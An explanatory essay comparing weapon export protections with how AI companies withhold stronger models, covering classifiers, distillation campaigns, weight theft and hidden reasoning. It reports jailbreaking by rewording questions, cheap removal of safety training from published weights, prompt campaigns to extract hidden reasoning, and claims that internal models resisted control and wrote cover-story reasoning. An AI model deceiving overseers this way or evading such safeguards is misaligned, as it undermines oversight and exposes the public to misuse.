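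Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told senators in 2013 that he was confident classified information about the F-35 was well protected, but not that unclassified information was. He said thefts of such information reduced the cost and time adversaries needed to develop their own designs. This is the clearest official statement that the thefts saved China time, but he did not say how much.

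The resemblance between China's J-35 stealth fighter and the F-35 is weak evidence of copying, though it is the evidence usually cited. Anyone can photograph an F-35, and designers who want to deflect radar waves tend to arrive at similar shapes. The J-35 also has two engines where the F-35 has one, so its engineers must have designed much of the rear of the aircraft themselves. The stolen files may have helped most with parts that photographs don't show, such as the radar and the cooling system.

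An intruder may need little skill to steal military data from a supplier, as a theft that Australia disclosed in October 2017 shows. An official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, told a conference that someone had taken about 30 gigabytes of data from an engineering subcontractor with about 50 employees. The files concerned the F-35, two other military aircraft, a guided bomb kit and several Australian naval ships. One person looked after all the company's computers. The intruder got in through software that the company had not updated for a year, and some of its systems still accepted "admin" as both user name and password.

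The intruder had access from July 2016, but the agency didn't learn of it until November. The government said the data was commercially sensitive but not classified, and did not blame China or anyone else. The intruder used a tool popular with Chinese hackers, but others can obtain it. The files contained some kind of design data, and there is no public evidence that they saved anyone time.

A large programme has many such suppliers. If 1,000 companies held useful data and each had a hypothetical 0.1 percent chance of a serious theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Perfect security on the main contractor's own computers would barely lower this figure.

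### Whether a stolen design is enough

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, whose study of German battleships and Chinese stealth fighters came up at the start, think that thefts like these help a rival much less than people assume. One reason they give is the complexity of modern weapons. By their count, the software of the F-4, a fighter of the late 1950s, had about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35's has more than five million. Every added part can also interfere with the others. A hundred parts form 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand parts form 499,500. Most pairs cause no trouble, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

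Even with perfect drawings, a thief could fail to build a working copy, because drawings seldom show the failures that led to a design or the skill needed to make it work. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division, described a test in which an early stealth aircraft suddenly became easy to see on radar because three screws were sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch.

The Gillis conclude that a rival can use stolen designs only if it already has laboratories, suppliers and engineers nearly as good as the victim's, in which case it needs the designs less.

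Jet engines support the argument that having a design is not enough to copy a weapon. China apparently had drawings of the F-35's engine by the early 2010s. But it first flew its J-20 stealth fighter with Russian engines, then used an interim Chinese one, and was still working to bring the intended engine into regular service in the 2020s. The difficulty was largely in materials and manufacturing, which engineers cannot learn from drawings.

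The argument is weaker as a reason to worry less about theft. The Gillis ask whether China has matched American weapons, but theft can save China years of work even if its weapons remain inferior. To use invented numbers, suppose China needed 20 years to develop a fighter without stolen files and 15 with them, while the United States had a lead of 25. China would still be behind when it finished, but the theft would have saved it five years. Nobody can observe how long the J-20 or J-35 would have taken without espionage, so neither side can use the finished aircraft to settle how much theft helped.

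Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the Gillis' argument in 2019, and part of the dispute is how widely it applies. A stealth fighter is one of the hardest weapons for a rival to imitate, whereas missiles and drones have fewer parts. The argument also does not cover countermeasures, such as those the Americans planned using Tolkachev's documents.

China's progress since then has made the study's title look dated. The J-20 entered service about 12 years after the F-22, but by outside estimates China has since built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. China flew two new tailless combat aircraft in December 2024 and launched J-35s from an aircraft carrier by electromagnetic catapult in 2025. The US Air Force said in 2025 that it expected its own next fighter, the F-47, to first fly in 2028, although American test aircraft for the programme had already flown.

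This is evidence against reading the study to mean that the American lead was safe. It is weaker evidence against the Gillis' explanation, because China spent three decades and a great deal of money building the kind of industry that the Gillis say an imitator needs. Theft probably helped China more as that industry improved, just as the captured Sidewinder had helped the Soviet Union more than China.

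### The routes compared

The last column of this table is partly guesswork, since a determined spy or hacker who fails one way may try another.

| Route | What the rival got | Protection it bypassed | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting pilot (Belenko, 1976) | a new MiG-25 of the Soviet standard, and a pilot who could explain it | secrecy about the aircraft, and any later downgrading for export | better treatment and screening of pilots; nothing built into the aircraft would have hidden its steel structure |
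| Spy in a design institute (Tolkachev, 1979–85) | documents on radars and missiles, some not yet fully operational | inferior radars in export versions | keeping the rule about building passes, and letting engineers borrow only what their own work required |
| Hackers with an expert guide (Su Bin's group, 2008–14) | C-17 files, drawings of F-22 parts, an F-35 test plan | anti-tamper protection and export controls | keeping design files off computers connected to the internet, and alarms for unusual copying |
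| Hacked subcontractor (Australia, 2016) | about 30 gigabytes on the F-35 and other equipment | the main contractors' own computer security | software updates and proper passwords, or giving a small company less data |

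## Public AI models weaker than internal ones, and what they leak

A company can sell answers from an AI model without handing over the model. Customers send questions to the company's servers and receive only the answers, so a rival cannot take the model apart as it could a captured missile. But the rival can train its own model on the answers, which is one of several reasons for a company to keep its best model, or that model's most sensitive abilities, away from the public.

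### What the companies hold back

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available on ordinary paid plans, while Mythos is for organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Fable has extra classifiers, programs that check for sensitive subjects. When one flags a question, an older model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 was already on sale when the first Fable appeared on 9 June 2026, so in November those applications were sending the public's flagged cybersecurity questions to a model at least five months old.

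Anthropic also has models that nobody outside the company can use. In August 2026 it disclosed one, called "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also covers a review done before staff may use a new model. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

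When Gemini 4 Carbon appeared in October 2026, Google restricted the whole model to selected users. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put it at the top of its index, nine points above Google's previous model, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to customers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

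OpenAI divided access to its Astra model by ability, much as Anthropic does. On 1 September, it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first give the strongest cybersecurity abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### How far behind the public is

For most work, Fable is barely weaker than Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. On Anthropic's test of cyberattack scenarios, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6 percent. Fable sends flagged questions to the older Opus 4.8, so on those questions the public model is probably more than nine points behind Mythos.

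Mythos Preview, an earlier version, gives the clearest measure of how long the lead over the public lasted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated 7 April. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Fable 5 came out 63 days after the card's date, and its underlying model was modestly better than the preview, so the public caught up with Anthropic's partners except on the flagged subjects. Anthropic's staff had the preview before the partners did, so their lead was longer.

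Gemini 4 Carbon led for a shorter time. Artificial Analysis ranked it first on 28 October, but by 18 November had put Fable 5.2, which anyone could buy, in first place.

Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz equates this to about a month of progress and suspects that the true gap was larger. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. But Mythos 5 also scored lower than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which had scored 54.8 percent, so a difference of a few points on this test means little. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

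By November 2026 the gap may have been much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources were anonymous and the report gives no measurement, but there is some public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The proofs are strong evidence of a lead in mathematics, but weaker evidence of a lead in ordinary office work, which no one has publicly measured for these models.

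### Why they hold models back

Misuse is the best-documented reason public AI models are weaker than internal ones. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that, without safeguards, people could use Fable 5's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage. In biology, the company judged that the unprotected model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

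The companies also acknowledge unfinished safety work. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even when this was costly. More seriously, Mills's sources said that the strongest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the models' written reasoning was sometimes a cover story. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Doing so protects the public from misuse by customers, but staff still give the model work on the company's own systems.

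Companies may also hold back models because they are expensive to serve, but this reason is mostly inferred. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Two months later Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, or 60 percent less. A company might well wait for savings like that before opening a model to everyone, but Anthropic stressed misuse as its reason for restricting Mythos. Safety monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing that OpenAI uses in development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, but OpenAI has that expense whether or not it releases the model.

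Fable's safeguards are meant in part to protect it from copying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a classifier for distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Another classifier looks for attempts to use Fable to build competing frontier models. Anthropic worries that developers who use Fable in these ways would build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

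The claim that Anthropic kept Model 2 internal to prevent copying is only an inference. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it trains without ever intending to release them. Mowshowitz thinks the model may have been too specialised for customers or too dangerous, or that Anthropic may have worried about speeding up other developers. A company also gains an advantage if its engineers work with a better model than competitors can buy. Commercial pressure can also favour release, since several employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

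### Answers without the weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, train it further and remove its safeguards. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and it cannot recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has much more control than one that releases them. It can check every question, send some to a weaker model, raise the price or close an account. Customers lost access to Fable 5 in 2026 until Anthropic restored it. A customer that had downloaded R1 could have kept using it through any such interruption at DeepSeek.

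A model's answers reveal very little about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using numerical details that the service supplied alongside its text. They did not recover the many other layers, so they could not run either model. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

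Theft of the weights would be far more damaging. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, and the classifiers are separate programs, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos.

### How distillation works

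Distillation is slower than stealing a model and produces a different one, but it requires only access to the original model's answers. Suppose a developer wants to make its own model, the student, better at mathematics. The developer sends 100,000 problems to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, with all the working if possible. It discards answers with a wrong result and trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time.

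At each step, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program calculates a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote. If p is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, and if p is 0.8, it is about 0.22. The program changes the student's weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this many times. The developer then tests the student on new problems to see whether it has learned to solve them or only to repeat the stored answers.

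AI companies often train cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, describes the method. In one experiment, a small network that learned to read handwritten digits in the ordinary way made 146 errors on 10,000 test images. It made 74 when it also learned from the probabilities that a larger network gave for all ten digits. The larger network itself made 67. From the probabilities, the small network could learn, for instance, that a certain 7 looked a little like a 1. A rival that queries a commercial model usually gets only the text of the answer, which contains less information.

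### What the student learns

A model that already knows a subject can learn to reason about it surprisingly well from a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model with 32 billion weights, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, mostly answers from R1, which has 671 billion weights. For comparison, it trained another copy of the Alibaba model by trial and error, without R1's answers.

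| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Same starting model, trained by trial and error | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The student scored seven to nine points below a teacher about 20 times its size. It scored well above the model that had learned by trial and error, with a lead of almost 26 points in mathematics.

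A student may need far fewer examples if the developer chooses them carefully. For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and kept the best 1,000. They trained another of Alibaba's 32-billion-weight models on these for 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model solved eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 before the training and 15 after it.

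Factual knowledge transfers much less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained fairly small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models barely improved on tests of facts and of skills that the training answers did not cover, and training on more answers helped little. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and the raters had missed their errors.

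These findings are compatible if most of the student model's knowledge comes from its earlier training. A thousand worked answers can train it to apply that knowledge, but they are too few to contain the facts of a whole science. Distillation therefore helps most when the copier already has a strong model, and the models available as students in 2025 were much stronger than those of 2023.

A student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up some of the teacher's traits without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before. This worked only when both models started from the same or a nearly identical model, so a rival that trains its own model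 on the output would probably not copy such traits.

The tests in mathematics and science have short answers that a computer can check, so they are weak evidence about longer work, such as the days-long engineering projects for which Anthropic now advertises Fable 5.2. Someone copying the model's ability to do such work would need records of whole projects, including the tools the model used and the mistakes it corrected. Each record costs much more than the answer to a competition problem, and the result is harder to judge.

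### The accusations of February 2026

In a memorandum to the US House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models and of disguising how it obtained access to them. OpenAI did not publish a count of the queries. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude.

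| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning over many steps, coding, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, and grading other models' answers |

That is roughly 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

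Buying 16 million answers is cheap compared with training a frontier model from scratch. If each answer had 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), they would cost $640,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, plus the cost of the questions.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each developer gained. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its own student models, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought they would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the much larger totals for Moonshot and MiniMax could have mattered more. But a small number of exchanges could still matter, since 1,000 well-chosen examples had a large effect on one kind of problem in the *s1* experiment.

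Outsiders also cannot check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic said it had identified the developers from network addresses, account data and information from other companies, but it did not publish the records. Some of the exchanges may have been ordinary programming work or comparisons between models. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for controls on AI chip exports, a policy it already supported.

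The three developers did not immediately respond to journalists' questions. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier suspicion in September 2025, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*, saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers but that the web pages in its training data contained many of them. This is plausible, since people often post such answers online, but it does not address what Anthropic alleged five months later. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied that Anthropic had itself taken training data on a massive scale, which bears on whether Anthropic is entitled to complain but not on whether the copying happened. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

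In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Beijing rejected the accusation. In June Anthropic added its distillation classifier to Fable 5.

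Despite distillation, the Chinese developers still trailed the American ones at the time of the accusations. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. A developer that distills a public model also starts late, because it has to wait for that model's release. But nobody knows how long the lag would have been without distillation.

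### Hiding the reasoning

Modern models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, and this text is valuable to anyone trying to copy the model. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Google also switched to summaries for Gemini in 2025, a few months after Muennighoff and colleagues had trained their student model on an earlier Gemini model's full reasoning.

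An experiment with much smaller models gives some idea of how much this hinders a copier. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues trained some students on a teacher's answers alone and others on its answers and explanations. On average, the students with the explanations did better with less than half as many examples. If the same ratio held for the campaigns Anthropic described, a copier without the reasoning would need at least twice as many answers. At the invented cost above, that would add about $640,000, which would hardly stop a well-funded company, but doubling the number of suspicious queries would make the campaign easier to notice.

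People trying to copy AI models want the models' hidden reasoning. Google reported in February 2026 that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning. Google said it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the hidden text, but it did not let outsiders check this.

Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest users. Developers complained in 2025 that they could no longer find the step at which Gemini had misunderstood their instructions. A summary of the reasoning may leave that step out. Customers who buy access by the token also usually pay for reasoning they cannot read.

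Another approach is to leave the reasoning visible but make it worse training material. Yash Savani and colleagues, in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), altered a model's choice of tokens so that student models trained on its reasoning learned less. Stronger alterations also made the model itself less accurate, so paying customers would get less accurate answers too.

### Detecting copiers, and the cost to everyone else

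Fable's classifiers were stricter than necessary at launch because Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, and they sometimes flagged harmless requests. All the safeguards together were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but Anthropic's announcement did not include a breakdown by subject or an estimate of how many flagged users were innocent.

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if copying is rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one session in 1,000 is an attempt at copying, and that the classifier detects 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of honest sessions. In a million sessions it would flag 900 attempts at copying and 9,990 honest sessions, so only about 8 percent of flagged sessions would be attempts at copying. A company can reduce such errors by looking at patterns across many accounts, since an honest customer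 seldom asks the same kind of question 100,000 times, but to do this it must keep and analyse what customers write.

Anthropic stores Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some businesses do not want this, and Anthropic is developing a system that would run the checks on the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without this storage.

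When a user is flagged in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead, and the user sees a notice saying so. Developers whose software connects directly to Fable get a refusal by default, and an automated job may stop halfway unless they have set up a replacement model. The replacement also limits copying, because anyone collecting answers on a flagged subject gets the weaker model's answers.

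The classifier for work on competing AI models has caused particular difficulty. Anthropic says it targets narrow tasks, such as building the systems that train frontier models, and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But on 11 June, two days after launch, the company announced that it had changed this safeguard to pass flagged requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do.

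A classifier can't retrieve answers that someone copying a model has already stored. A company can fully prevent outsiders from distilling a model only by giving them no answers from it, as Anthropic did with Model 2. The company then earns nothing from customers for that model, and honest users have to use a weaker one. Copying can begin as soon as the company releases the model. Anthropic says MiniMax took less than a day to switch to a new Claude model.

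## How closely held-back AI models match export weapons

OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Fable are both weaker than the best models their makers had. Only gpt-oss resembles an exported tank, because people can download it, keep it and take it apart. Fable's customers never receive a copy of the model, so the comparison with arms exports fits some protections better than others.

### A weaker public model as an export version

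Fable and Mythos share the same weights, and classifiers keep Fable's customers from using the most sensitive abilities. This is more like locking some of an F-35's radar modes in software than like removing the better radar, as the MiG-23MS's designers did. However, a buyer could still study the hardware of a locked radar, while Fable's customers can't study the model because it and the classifiers are on servers they don't control.

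Users can try to get past the classifiers, though. People call this "jailbreaking", the word the Dutch state secretary used about the F-35, but jailbreaking an AI model is much easier to attempt. A user rewords a forbidden question until the classifier misses it, and can try hundreds of versions in an evening. The company can also respond faster than an arms maker, by changing the classifier for every customer at once.

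The Soviet Union downgraded the MiG-23MS mainly to protect secrets, whereas Anthropic restricts Fable mainly to prevent misuse. Fable's classifier against distillation protects the model from being copied, but its other classifiers are more like the limits the United States places on what Israel's neighbours can do militarily.

The US government also knows who its buyers are and can spend a year reviewing one request. An AI company with millions of customers has to restrict topics instead, which inconveniences honest biologists. The closest equivalent to an arms sale review is the verification that organisations go through to get access to Mythos.

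### Servers instead of anti-tamper

Anti-tamper protection slows down a rival that already has the weapon, whereas a company that keeps a model on its own servers tries to stop rivals from getting the model at all. In the formula for expected loss, keeping the model on those servers lowers p, the chance of access, instead of raising d, the delay.

Withholding the weights works well against customers. Researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models but could not run either one. Hackers can still steal the weights, though, and a theft would probably do more immediate harm than the thefts of F-35 files did. The Gillis argue that stolen drawings are of limited use without factories and skilled engineers. Weights are the finished product, and a thief needs only enough suitable chips and software to run them, so T, the time needed to exploit the secret, could be a few days.

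A rival that stole a model's weights would have a working model, whereas stolen weapon drawings may take years to turn into a weapon. But the rival would learn much less from the weights than from drawings about how the product was made, and it would still not know how to train the next model.

### Weights and source code

A model's weights are more like compiled software than source code. An engineer can read source code to find out why a radar ignores slow objects. Even the people who trained a model cannot read its weights this way, although researchers can work out parts of what the weights do. The closest equivalents of source code are the training data and the training programs. An F-35 buyer has the compiled software but not the source code, while a Fable customer has neither the weights nor the training data.

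Someone with the weights can also change a model much more easily than an air force can change compiled flight software. They can train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, without understanding how it works. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a model whose weights Meta had published, and the model kept its general abilities. A company that withholds weights therefore prevents more than Washington does by withholding source code.

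### Revocable accounts and controlled updates

An F-35 would become less useful only gradually without American support, but a customer loses access to a hosted AI model as soon as the company closes their account. In this respect the model is more like the Starshield terminals that stopped working properly on fast Ukrainian drones.

However, faster control does not give the company more influence. A country that has bought 40 fighters can't replace them for many years, but a business can often switch to a competing model in days or weeks. The company has the most influence where no competitor offers the same abilities, as may be true of some of Mythos's cybersecurity abilities. A customer that loses its account also keeps the answers it saved and can keep training a student model on them.

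### Testing and copying without the object

An engineer must obtain a missile's seeker before testing it against thousands of simulated decoys, but anyone with a credit card can test Fable. The three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation allegedly sent Claude more than 16 million questions.

But the seller can watch these tests. Anthropic could count the questions, see which subjects they covered and try to stop the campaign while it was going on, whereas American officials could only guess what Chinese engineers had done with the EP-3's computers.

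Copying an AI model takes much less understanding than copying a missile. Watching a Sidewinder hit its target a million times would not teach anyone how to build one, but someone with a million of a model's answers can train another model to give similar answers without knowing how many layers the original has or how its developer trained it. The new model may still be worse than the original, and the copier needs a strong model to start with, much as the Soviet Union needed a capable missile industry to copy the Sidewinder.

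Public models usually trail internal ones by months, while generations of fighters are decades apart. The F-15 entered American service in 1976 and the F-22 in 2005.

A short lead also makes delaying release a practical protection. If the seller waits w years before letting anyone have the product, the expected loss becomes:

p × L × max(0, H − w − T)

In the earlier weapon example, H is ten years and T is three, so the seller would have to wait seven years to reduce the loss to zero. If an AI model will be obsolete in nine months and a rival needs four months to copy it, waiting five months is enough. (These numbers are also invented.) But the company loses five months of sales and has only four months left to sell the model before it is obsolete.

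### gpt-oss as an export version

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Two days later it released GPT-5 without publishing its weights. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights and can run on a single high-end chip.

In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 80.1 percent of the advanced science questions in GPQA Diamond without extra tools, against 85.7 percent for GPT-5. It was further behind on SWE-bench Verified, a practical test in which models repair real software, scoring 62.4 percent against GPT-5's 74.9 percent.

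The weaker model OpenAI released is the closest match to a "monkey model" among AI systems, because OpenAI keeps a better version for itself and cannot recall the one it released, just as DeepSeek cannot recall R1.

A weaker version can also reveal something about the better one, as export MiG-23s did to American pilots. A competitor can see from the gpt-oss files how OpenAI structured a modern model. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, each with 128 small networks called experts, and uses only four experts per layer for each token. GPT-5 may have a similar structure, but a competitor can't confirm that from the files.

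A model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the size of those numbers hints at how often the token appeared in training. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025), an online analysis, used this to find odd Chinese phrases from spam and adult websites. GPT-5 recognised some of the same phrases, which suggests that its training data contained them too. This is a minor secret, but it shows that a published model can help someone choose better questions for a hosted one.

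OpenAI tried to ensure that the published models would not be dangerous even if a skilled attacker used them. It filtered some material on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards out of the training data. Then, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imitated an attacker by training gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for high risk in those fields.

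The Pentagon's tests before an export check whether the protection works. OpenAI's researchers instead assumed that the model's safety training would fail, and measured what capabilities an attacker would then have. Their result was limited by how well they carried out the attack themselves, and attackers have had more than a year since then to find better methods.

Filtering training data is like removing a part from a weapon, whereas training a model to refuse questions is like locking a feature in software. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands further training. They removed texts with knowledge relevant to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such texts,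 and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use the dangerous information if someone put it in the question. Filtering is therefore a form of anti-tamper protection for published weights, and like other forms, it delays attackers. An attacker who has the texts, or enough money to train for longer, can probably get around it.

gpt-oss differs from Suvorov's monkey model in two ways. First, OpenAI did not present it as its best work, and the release of GPT-5 two days later would have disproved any such claim. Second, Moscow decided which governments got the T-72M, whereas anyone can download gpt-oss, including a Chinese military laboratory.

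The US government does not choose them either. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an export category for the weights of the most advanced models, with an exemption for published ones. It soon said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American company does not need approval from any equivalent of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency to publish a model.

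### Downgraded AI chips for China

The US government decides which AI chips China can buy. These chips are physical objects, like weapons, but American officials restrict them because of what China could do with them, such as training military AI, rather than to keep China from learning how they work.

The government rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

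The first rules, in October 2022, stopped exports of chips that combined high processing performance with a connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China. Nvidia reduced the connection speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and cut most of the chip's capacity for high-precision arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers mostly do not, but left its total processing performance (TPP) unchanged.

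In October 2023 the US government dropped connection speed from its test, which put the H800 over the limit. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the new restrictions began for chips of this kind.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Connection (GB/s) | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 | ban from 2022; case-by-case review from January 2026 |
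| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 | ban from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | halt in April 2025; sales allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 | case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | normally refused |

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But when a chip runs a trained model to generate answers, it often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating. The H20's memory is about 19 percent faster than the H100's, so the H20 is better for some of this work.

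### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total training time as 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding the cost of earlier experiments.

The slower connection was an obstacle because the model's experts were on many chips that constantly had to exchange data. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts in at most four machines. They also assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication, and arranged the work so that most data travelled while the chips were calculating. These software changes made up for much of what Nvidia had removed from the hardware. When V3 appeared in December 2024, it was competitive with leading American models such as GPT-4o on many tests.

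The H800 was a mild downgrade, so its failure to hold DeepSeek back is weak evidence about stricter ones. By total processing performance (TPP) alone, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to replace its 2,048 H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American export controls, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

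### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal on CNBC on 15 July. He said the United States did not sell China "our best stuff, not our second best stuff, not even our third best". He also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

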